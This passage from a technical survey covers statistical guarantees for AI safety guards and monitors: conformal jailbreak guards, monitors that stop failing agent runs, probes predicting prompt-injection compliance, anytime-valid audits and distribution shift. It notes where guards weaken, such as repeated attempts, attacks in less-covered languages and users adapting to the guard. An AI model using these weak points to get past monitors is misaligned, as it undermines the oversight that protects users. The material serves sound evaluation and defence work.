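Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it seems. They describe a developer who, for each conversation, draws an attacker at random from a finite pool and asks for the best attempt to mislead the model. The conversations are exchangeable even though the turns within them are not, because the attacker adapts from turn to turn. They suggest a developer could collect such data by hiring randomly selected teams of testers.

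The argument is correct for a new attack by another random member of the same pool. However, it requires drawing a tester at random for each conversation, and a developer that hires a team would probably not do that. Suppose ten testers each hold ten conversations, and the next attack comes from an eleventh tester. Each calibration conversation shares its tester with nine others, but the new one shares its tester with none, so the order matters and the 101 conversations are not exchangeable. The developer could use one conversation per tester, or treat each tester's ten conversations as one observation.

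The argument also fails when the pool changes. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the guard on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three. The guarantee held in most but not all cases. They say a main limitation of their method is that new attacks are continually being developed, and they leave correcting for such shifts to future work.

Deploying a guard can itself cause a distribution shift. The calibration testers did not face the guard, while real users see which conversations it ends and can change their next attempt. Repeated attempts weaken the protection even if users learn nothing from them. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, a user with 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 95% guarantee is a rate per conversation, so a company that wants to limit the share of users who ever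 obtain harmful content has to calibrate on all of a user's conversations together.

### A guarantee for the average case

Like other conformal guarantees, this one is an average over new conversations and calibration sets, so the rate for a particular group of users can be lower than 95%. If the guard stops 98% of attacks in English, which are 90% of the total, and 68% of attacks in other languages, the average is still 95%. To guarantee the rate for each language, the developer has to calibrate a separate threshold for each, using at least 19 malicious conversations in that language.

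The 95% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may stop fewer attacks. If the conversations are independent and no two scores are equal, 99 calibration conversations yield a threshold that stops fewer than 95% of future attacks about 44% of the time, and fewer than 90% about 2.5% of the time. With 19 conversations, the chance of stopping fewer than 90% is 14%. A company calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months, so the effect of an unlucky calibration set lasts just as long.

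A stricter guarantee limits the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produces a threshold with too high an error rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that an auditor needs 59 independent harmless episodes to be 95% confident that a threshold causes false alarms in at most 5% of harmless episodes, because 59 is the smallest $m$ for which $0.95^m$ is at most 5%. The same calculation applies to missed attacks. With 99 calibration conversations, the threshold would have to stop 98 in time instead of 95.

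Like the exact binomial interval, the stricter guarantee requires independence, so 59 conversations with a single tester would not be enough.

Gao also tested monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. Two thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao classifies as a mismatch between calibration and test data. Another benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. The stricter guarantee needs 29 even for a 10% limit, so the monitor set no threshold.

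### Stopping runs that are going to fail

Conf-Guard limits missed attacks but not false refusals. For an agent that does long tasks, a company may care more about the opposite error, stopping a run that would have succeeded. The auditor can limit this error by calibrating on successful runs instead of failed ones. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) and *Learn then Bet* (Chen and colleagues) each propose a method for doing this.

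| | Conf-Guard | E-valuator | Learn then Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limited | Harmful reply shown | Successful run stopped | Successful run stopped, with a separate bound on missed failures |
| Labeled data | Malicious conversations | Successful and failed runs; threshold from successful ones | Successful and failed runs |
| Main assumption | Exchangeable conversations | Independent successful runs from one distribution | Exchangeable runs within each class, and a stable learning method |
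| Type of guarantee | On average over calibration sets | For most calibration sets | For most training sets |

E-valuator starts with a verifier, a model that scores the agent's progress after each step. It compares how likely the scores so far are in failed and in successful runs:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}.$$

If both probabilities were known exactly, $M_t$ would be an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. A successful run would then have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $M_t = 20$, no matter how many steps it took. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio with a simple classifier fitted at every step, so this limit may not hold. They therefore choose a threshold using a separate calibration set, again reducing each successful run to one number, its largest $M_t$.

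Allowing a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and a probability $\delta$ that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that exceeds this rate, limits the average false-alarm rate to $\alpha + \delta$. For an average of at most 5%, $\alpha$ could be 4.5% and $\delta$ 0.5%. The calibration set then needs at least 116 successful runs, whereas 19 are enough for the average guarantee alone.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with two tool-using agents and a reasoning model on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. It kept false alarms below the limit on all six. With a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms. A single threshold on the raw scores, calibrated in the same way, flagged only 36% of failing runs. On the mathematics set MATH, stopping runs early used 16% fewer tokens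 but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%. Each test split a single dataset at random into calibration and test runs, which makes the runs exchangeable by design, so the results do not show how the method performs when the tasks change.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that E-valuator had less advantage over a single threshold. They compared two versions of E-valuator with calibrated thresholds on the same verifier scores, using mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and the simple thresholds were competitive. On the mathematics problems, the E-valuator versions detected more wrong solutions but raised the alarm later than the thresholds, which did so after about half of the steps. Delay was measured only on the failures that a method detected, so a method that also catches difficult, late failures looks slower.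 On conversations with human testers, a version of E-valuator detected the largest share of harmful cases, but no method reached 80%.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. When false alarms were limited to about 30%, monitors found over 90% of wrong solutions using scores from a specialised verifier, and about half using the model's own word probabilities.

### Learn then Bet: readable rules and accumulated evidence

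Chen and colleagues replace the verifier with rules that a person can read, such as "the agent has repeated an earlier action and the tool call has failed". An algorithm searches for a combination of rules that fires often in failed runs and seldom in successful ones. Let $X_s$ be 1 if any rule fires at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. The evidence against the run is

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

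where $p_0$ is a reference rate of firing and $\lambda$ here sets the size of each bet. The monitor stops the run when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

In their experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78, $\lambda$ about 0.328 and $\alpha$ 0.01. The evidence is multiplied by 1.065 on each step when a rule fires and by 0.768 on each step when none fires. The evidence grows only if rules fire on more than about 81% of steps. Even if they fire on every step, it doesn't reach the threshold of 100 until step 73, so a brief run of tool errors is not enough to stop the agent.

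Using the same runs to learn the rules and set the reference rate saves data, but the rules may fit those runs too closely. Chen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which roughly means that replacing some training runs with others from the same class seldom changes the monitor's behaviour much. They also assume that runs within each class are exchangeable, and they prove bounds on both kinds of error that hold for most training sets. They note that exchangeability alone would not generally give such bounds.

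The monitor was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, with a small coding agent. The algorithm learned its rules from 180 runs, of which only 34 had succeeded. On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes, and saved 34% of the tokens. The success rate was 18.3% across all 120 runs and 21.6% among those allowed to continue, but the number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19.

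The false-alarm rate is 3 in 22, or 13.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 35%. The theorem adds little assurance with so few successful runs, because even with perfect stability, the simplified form of the bound allows a false-alarm rate of more than 36% at 95% confidence. An auditor would have to collect many more successful runs before promising a low rate of wrongly stopped runs.

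## Choosing tests adaptively and checking results repeatedly

After each result, an auditor can stop and report, or choose another test to run. The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume that the auditor decided when to stop and which tests to run before seeing any data. Stopping when the result looks decisive breaks this assumption, and so does choosing tests based on earlier failures.

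### Stopping when the result looks decisive

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when it is checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each additional check is another chance to miss. With normally distributed data, the chance of at least one miss rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten. If the auditor keeps checking forever, the interval is certain to miss eventually.

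The problem is older than AI. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the mathematician William Feller noticed it in 1940 in research on extra-sensory perception. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

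Ameur and colleagues simulated audits with repeated checks. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed to remain valid across all checks, did so in 99.5%.

Allowing for repeated checks makes the interval wider. Ameur and colleagues report that the confidence sequence was wider on average at the last check, but they don't report by how much. A standard calculation for normally distributed data gives an idea of the size of the difference. A common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be as narrow as possible at one particular sample size, extends about 3.0 standard errors to each side at that point, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. This makes it about 55% wider, and matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many episodes.

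Some evaluators already stop early without such a correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops testing once a Bayesian 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. In nine test settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. The tool requires exchangeable observations within each group of tasks and a random order of items. Pilditch warns that adaptive item selection, or a model that changes during the evaluation, may invalidate the decision to stop.

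In theory, a Bayesian interval does not depend on why the auditor stopped. Ramdas and colleagues accept this for a prior that expresses the statistician's own beliefs, but note problems with default priors, which optstop uses unless the user changes them. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and emphasises that the tool guarantees an interval's width, not its coverage.

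The tool also delays stopping when the measured score is below 1%, so that it does not miss rare successes. An auditor looking for rare failures would have to score each failure as 1 and each success as 0 to benefit from this safeguard.

### A bet against a 5% failure rate

Confidence sequences and related tests treat an audit as a series of bets. Suppose a company states that its agent fails in at most 5% of episodes. An auditor who suspects a rate of 15% starts with one unit of play money and bets all of it on every episode. A failure multiplies the money by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, about 0.895. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the failure rate is 15% divided by its probability if the rate is 5%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this ratio is the best possible bet when the alternative is fully specified.

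If the true rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If the true failure rate is below 5%, the auditor loses money on average, and the auditor's money is a supermartingale. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop. The auditor's money is an e-process for the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 5%.

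Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can reach a high value by luck. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use it as the basis for tests that allow checking at any time. For an e-process $E_t$ and any error rate $\alpha$, if the hypothesis is true, then

$$P\Big(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\Big) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the company's claim is true and the auditor stops as soon as the money reaches 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the average amount at stopping would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible for an e-process. So the auditor can check after every episode and reject the claim when the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

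The table shows the evidence after 20 episodes.

| Failures in 20 episodes | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 45.8 |

After 20 episodes, it takes five failures to cross the threshold. But the auditor checks along the way, and four failures within the first 16 episodes would already have brought the evidence to at least 21. The rejection would stand even if the next four episodes succeeded. An exact binomial test planned for 20 episodes would reject the 5% claim with only four failures, whenever they occurred, but the auditor could use it only once.

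Choosing 15% as the alternative affects how quickly the test can detect a false claim, but not its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 15%, the average number of episodes needed for the evidence to reach 20 is between 43 and 58. If the true rate is 8%, the company's claim is still false, but the evidence tends to shrink, because it grows in the long run only when the true rate is above about 9.2%. An auditor who is unsure which alternative to use can divide the money among several in advance and add up the results, which also gives an e-process. Reporting only the most successful of several bets would not be valid.

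A confidence sequence uses the same idea for every possible failure rate. For each candidate rate $\theta$, the auditor puts half the money on a higher rate and half on a lower one. With $Y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the evidence against $\theta$ is

$$E_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big[1 + \lambda(Y_i - \theta)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big[1 - \lambda(Y_i - \theta)\big],$$

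where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The 95% confidence sequence consists, after each episode, of all the rates whose evidence is still below 20. Ameur and colleagues average over several bet sizes and replace $Y_i$ with an estimate from random human review. If people review only a tenth of the episodes, each bet has to be smaller than 0.1, so the interval narrows slowly.

### The dependence that the test allows

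The 5% test does not require independent episodes. It requires that, if the company's claim is true,

$$P(\text{episode } t \text{ fails} \mid \text{everything before it}) \le 5\%$$

for every episode. "Everything before it" includes all the information that the auditor used to choose the next test or to decide whether to continue. Within this limit, the probability can change from one episode to the next, and the auditor can choose tests in any way.

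An agent can violate the condition even when its overall failure rate is low. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time after a success but 30% of the time after a failure, perhaps because it leaves damaged files behind. Its long-run failure rate is only 2.8%, but its chance of failure rises above 5% after each failure, and a run of failures can push the evidence above 20. The auditor could then correctly report that the chance of failure was sometimes above 5%, but not that the long-run rate was.

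The same distinction matters for the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which researchers often use for dependent data. The version in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) concerns deviations $D_1, \dots, D_n$ whose expected value, given the past, is always zero and whose size never exceeds $B$:

$$P\Big(\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t\Big| \ge u\Big) \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2B^2n}\Big).$$

To apply the bound to an audit, let $X_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, let $p_t$ be the probability of that failure given the past, and set $D_t = X_t - p_t$, so $B = 1$. Over 1,000 turns, the average of the $X_t$ is within 8.6 percentage points of the average of the $p_t$ with 95% confidence. A sharper version, which uses the fact that each $D_t$ lies in a range of length 1, reduces this to 4.3 points. As stated, the bound applies to one sample size chosen in advance.

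However, it concerns the average of the $p_t$, which may differ greatly from the failure rate in the population. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of opening the wrong customer's account in the first turn of a 1,000-turn conversation. If it does, every turn fails, and otherwise none does. Over many such conversations, 10% of turns fail.

| First turn | Observed failure rate | Average chance given the past | Population rate |
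|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | 100% | 99.91% | 10% |
| Right account | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |

The first two numbers in each row are almost equal, as the inequality guarantees. The first turn determines every later turn, so predicting each later turn from the previous ones is easy. But the auditor has seen only one conversation and knows almost nothing about the 10%.

More advanced methods also target the average conditional mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) does not assume that the conditional mean stays constant. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives intervals for a running average of conditional means when observations are dependent. An auditor who wants the population rate instead has to draw whole conversations at random and make one bet per conversation.

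### Auditor against model

An adaptive audit often tests whether the agent does badly on any kind of task. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) frames this question as two opposed hypotheses. It defines a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of all cases, such as 5%, and on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen limit, such as 85%. The auditor also sets a budget $m$, the number of cases allowed for finding a failure mode.

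| | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | No failure mode exists. | By case $m$ at the latest, the auditor has begun to choose only failure modes. |
| Evidence against it | Wrong answers in the chosen subgroups | Right answers in the chosen subgroups, from case $m$ onwards |
| If the evidence reaches 20 | The system fails the audit. | The system passes the audit. |
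| What remains unknown | Which subgroup is weak, and how weak | Whether another auditor would find a failure mode |

At each step, the auditor uses all earlier results to choose a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and checks the answer. The draw must be random because an auditor who picks individual cases by hand may find a group much smaller than 5%, which would not contradict the model's hypothesis. The same can happen when a language model writes the test cases, because nobody knows exactly what population they represent. Zhou and colleagues advise auditors in that situation to say that their results apply to the generated cases.

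Zhou and colleagues prove that before case $m$, no valid test can reject a false hypothesis more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. For example, an auditor who has found nothing in 39 cases may still find a failure mode at the 40th, and the first 39 results would look the same whether or not that failure mode exists.

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error rate. But both can be false if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it. The system can then pass, which is a correct result for that particular audit. Passing shows only that at least one subgroup chosen from case $m$ onwards met the accuracy limit, so the auditor had not settled on failure modes by that point. An auditor who is bad at finding failure modes would therefore pass almost any system.

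A pass is stronger evidence that a system has no failure mode if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning it eventually settles on a failure mode whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. One consistent strategy is to test random cases and train a model on the results to predict where the system fails. The theorem does not give a budget at which a pass becomes good evidence.

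### Decisions from about twenty cases

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in chemistry, biology and physics. They simulated whether each answer was correct, and lowered the accuracy in chemistry by different amounts. Chemistry accuracy ranged from 25% to 40% in the most severe case and from 60% to 77% in the mildest. Accuracy in the other subjects stayed at 85% or more. The limit was 85%, the budget $m$ was 40, and an audit could use at most 250 cases. They repeated each setting 100 times, with questions drawn from the existing set or written by a language model.

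They compared fixed strategies, such as sampling equally from every known group, with an adaptive auditor that retrained a small neural network after each answer to find the questions the system handled worst. The adaptive auditor detected failure modes much more often. The fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode, so a pass can be misleading. When no failure mode existed, all methods usually passed the system, but the adaptive auditor needed many more cases to do so because it was better at finding the questions the system handled less well.

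The best version of the test for the adaptive auditor modified the simple bet by adjusting its size to the failure rate observed so far and spreading the money over many possible starting points. Spreading the money helps because the auditor may need time to find the weak subgroup, and with the simple bet, all the early failed guesses count against the auditor.

The lowest numbers of cases, 15 to 25, came from an auditor who already knew the failure mode. The test needs little data once the auditor knows where to look, and finding a weak subgroup usually takes longer than proving that it is weak. For example, if the accuracy in a subgroup is 50% and the limit is 85%, the best bet multiplies the evidence by 3.33 for each wrong answer and by 0.59 for each right one. The evidence then reaches 20 after 9 to 13 cases on average.

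A second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model's output was compared with human labels in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% limit. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it came to sample the weak ones more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). The same version of the test again worked best, except in comparison with an auditor that was given some of the weak categories at the start.

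Even with the error guarantee, the results of this experiment support a conclusion about the notes tested more strongly than one about new patients. The 2,268 comparisons come from only 81 notes, and a confusing note may cause errors in several categories.

A third experiment, with simulated errors on 11,788 photographs of birds, showed similar trends. In the GPQA tests, budgets of 10 and 70 cases gave results similar to those for 40. All the experiments used automatic auditors, so they do not show how well the method works when people choose the tests.

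### From selected failures to an average rate

An adaptive audit can prove that a weakness exists, but the share of tests the agent fails does not estimate its average failure rate. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time on the 100 refund tasks in a bank of 1,000 and 2% of the time on the other 900, so its average failure rate is 4.8%. An auditor who notices the refund problem and spends 80 of 100 tests on it will see about 24 failures, a rate of 24%.

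The auditor can correct this by choosing each task at random with known probabilities. Let $N$ be the number of tasks in the bank and $q_t(j)$ the probability of choosing task $j$ for test $t$. If $I_t$ is the task actually chosen and $Y_t$ is 1 for a failure, the estimate

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{Y_t}{N q_t(I_t)}$$

is correct on average for a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance. If the auditor picks a refund task with probability 80% each time, every refund task is eight times as likely to be drawn as under equal sampling, so each refund failure counts as 1/8. Each of the other tasks is drawn at 2/9 of the equal rate, so its failures count 4.5 times. On average, 24 refund failures and 0.4 others give (24/8 + 0.4 × 4.5)/100, or 4.8%.

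The selection probabilities may depend on all earlier results, but the auditor has to set them before each draw and give every task some chance of selection. If an auditor decides to write twenty more refund tasks, those tasks have no selection probability, so weighting can't correct for the choice. They are useful for finding and describing failures, but the auditor has to leave them out of the estimate of the average. Random human review of a judge's labels relies on the same kind of weighting.

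*CELEUS* (2026) combines such weights with an e-process. It uses a smaller language model to predict the errors of a larger one, then chooses questions where that prediction is likely to be wrong. Without the weights, the estimated error rate was off by about 1 percentage point on two benchmarks and 2 points on a third.

The method needed 3,242 labels to reach an interval 5 points wide on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, compared with 8,144 for a simpler e-process with uniform sampling. The method's type of interval needed 5,110 labels when it used no predictions and every remaining question was equally likely to be chosen, so about 60% of the saving did not come from how questions were selected.

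The paper also tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which groups questions using results it has already seen, although its proof assumes fixed groups. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals at stopping missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods. Even with the right weights, a point estimate can be biased when the stopping time depends on the data, so the auditor has to rely on the interval.

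Choosing tests adaptively does not always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that drawing questions uniformly at random sometimes narrowed a confidence sequence faster than more complicated rules. One reason is that a failure on a question with a low selection probability gets a large weight, which forces the auditor to bet cautiously. In their method, if one question has only a tenth of the selection probability it would have under uniform sampling, the largest bet that is always allowed against an estimate that is too low falls from at least 0.5 to less than 0.1.

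### When the target does not stay fixed

The confidence sequence of Ameur and colleagues requires a stable target, meaning that the expected success rate of the next episode does not depend on what happened in earlier ones. They state that this holds when one unchanged agent is tested on independently drawn tasks, but not when tasks are clustered or drawn without replacement from a small benchmark, or when the agent is updated or several agents are mixed.

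When tasks are clustered, such as bugs from one code repository, earlier results help predict the next one. If the repositories are independent draws, the auditor can treat each repository as the unit and bet on its overall failure rate. This allows far fewer bets, only 12 for a benchmark with 12 repositories.

In a small benchmark, each completed task changes the mix of remaining tasks, as in the earlier ten-task example. CELEUS handles this by estimating the average over the whole benchmark at each step, using the known results and weighting only the new result. Drawing tasks with replacement also keeps this average as the target, but some draws repeat earlier tasks.

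Both remedies support conclusions only about the benchmark, not about other tasks. To cover other tasks, CELEUS assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from a larger population and adds a margin that depends only on the size of the benchmark. The margin is 0.6 percentage points on each side for a pool of 68,221 questions. For 500 tasks it would be 6.6 points, even if the auditor ran all 500.

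An auditor may only want to know which of two agents would win on the complete benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results to see how many tasks this takes. The criteria allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in each direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons, and required tasks from every group. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. These shares describe the published results and do not guarantee that a future audit can stop at the same point.

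If a provider replaces the model halfway through an audit, a confidence sequence for a fixed rate loses its guarantee because there is no longer a single rate to estimate. The test of the 5% limit remains valid, but a rejection may be due to the old version, so the auditor should start a new bet, with one unit of money, for each version.

If nobody notices the update, the old bet can also delay detection of a new problem. After 300 episodes without a failure, the evidence has shrunk so much that the agent would have to fail 34 times in a row to raise it above 20. Monitoring a released agent therefore requires change detection, which keeps starting new bets.

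## Detecting and correcting for shift after release

An auditor's failure rate or threshold reflects the agent, users and tools at the time the data were collected. Any of these can change after release. The auditor then has to notice the change, find out whether it does harm, and correct the guarantee, often with only a few new labels.

### Causes of shift

| Cause | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
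| New users or tasks | A travel agent starts serving companies, which make longer requests. | The mix of requests |
| Changed tools | The booking system starts returning prices in another currency. | The outcome of the same request |
| New model or prompt | The company tells the agent to reason before it answers. | The agent's actions and the monitor's scores for the same request |
| Feedback | A monitor stops suspicious episodes, and users reword their requests. | Which situations arise and which outcomes the company sees |

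If only the mix of requests changes, the old labels remain correct but appear in the wrong proportions. The auditor can correct for this using unlabeled new requests. If the tools, model or prompt change, the old labels may be wrong even for identical requests, so the auditor needs new ones.

A stopping rule can distort the data used to recalibrate it. Suppose a monitor stops the 5% of harmless episodes with the highest suspicion scores. A month later, the company sets a new threshold at the 95th percentile of the harmless episodes that ran to their end. None of these scored above the old threshold, so the new one falls at the 90.25th percentile of all harmless episodes (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). The monitor now stops 9.75% of harmless episodes, although neither the agent nor its users have changed. After ten such recalibrations, it stops 43% of them (1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43).

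To avoid this, the company has to include stopped episodes in the calibration data. People can review a random sample of them, and if a reviewer cannot tell how an episode would have ended, the agent can finish it in an isolated copy of the environment. Including stopped episodes does not help when users react to the rule itself, for example by rewording an attack after a guard such as Conf-Guard has stopped it.

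### Coverage at the old threshold

Let $\hat q$ be the threshold from the old calibration set, and let $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the share of scores in current use that are at most $x$. Coverage after the shift is

$$P(S_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) = F_{\text{new}}(\hat q).$$

A shift therefore affects coverage only if it changes the share of scores below the threshold. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless episodes follow a normal distribution, and 95% of them lie below the threshold. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, only 87% stay below it, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 13%. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the false alarm rate falls to 1.6%, but the scores of harmful episodes may have fallen too, in which case the monitor misses more of them.

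Changing the prompt alone can break a guarantee on a model's error rate. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (July 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model set up to answer science questions only when its confidence passed a threshold. They chose the threshold so that at most 10% of the answers it gave would be wrong, then changed the prompt.

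| Prompt | Wrong answers, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

The formal wording did no harm, but the reasoning prompt raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Recalibration brought the error rate back within the limit, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. According to Salem and colleagues, the reasoning prompt made the model spread its probability over more answers. This explains why it answered fewer questions at the old threshold, but not why more of its answers were wrong. Either the model became less accurate or its confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy.

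Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models read other agents' unanimous wrong answers.

### Limiting the loss with total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance is 0.05, the probability of any event differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two distributions.

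Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use this distance to limit the loss of coverage. The auditor gives each of the $n$ calibration cases a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and sets the threshold at a weighted quantile of their scores. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

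Here $Z$ is the sequence of all cases, including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. If the cases are independent, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

The table gives the guaranteed minimum for a 90% target, assuming equal weights and many calibration cases, all at the same distance from the new case.

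| Distance | Calibration cases may differ in distribution | Calibration cases share one distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 − 9.75 ≈ 80% | 90 − 5 = 85% |
| 0.3 | 90 − 51 = 39% | 90 − 30 = 60% |

The right-hand column follows from a simpler argument, which applies when only the new case comes from a different distribution. Coverage would be at least 90% without the shift, and the shift can lower the probability of any event by at most the distance between the two distributions, so coverage is at least 90% minus that distance.

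Both columns describe the worst case. In the example with normally distributed scores, a shift of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.20. The bound then guarantees only 75% coverage, while the actual coverage is 87%. The bound is also of little use for strict limits, because a distance of 0.05 allows an error rate of 1% to become 6%. Because the auditor seldom knows the distance, the bound is better suited to planning than to certifying a threshold.

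The weights are useful when the distribution drifts slowly. Barber and colleagues suggest $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$, with $\rho$ slightly below 1, so that recent cases count most. If the distance to the new case grows by at most $\varepsilon$ for each case further back, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is 2 percentage points. After a sudden change $k$ cases ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With the same $\rho$, this bound is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

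Discounting older cases faster leaves the auditor with less effective data. The weights add up to less than $\rho/(1-\rho)$ however many cases there are, so the threshold is finite only if $\alpha$ is larger than $1-\rho$. A 95% guarantee therefore needs a $\rho$ above 0.95. The auditor must also choose the weights without looking at the scores.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on two and a half years of records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the values. Weighted intervals covered 89.0% and were about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, which shows that the order of the data caused the shortfall.

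### Weighting by likelihood ratios

If the auditor knows how the mix of requests has changed, the weights can correct for it exactly. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each old case by a likelihood ratio $w(x)$, the probability of request $x$ in current use divided by its probability in the calibration data. The weighted share of case $i$ is

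$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(X_{n+1})},$$

and the threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores with these shares. The share of the new case counts as an infinitely high score.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration requests are short and 200 are long, while new users send equal numbers of each. Short requests get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The effective sample size is

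$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}562.5} = 640.$$

Tibshirani and colleagues changed the mix of cases in a test using aircraft wing noise measurements, and the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. This requires many new requests but no new labels. Errors in the estimate affect the coverage. Requests of a kind that never occurred in the old data have no finite weight. Weighting whole trajectories is much harder, because multiplying many ratios can reduce the effective sample size to almost nothing.

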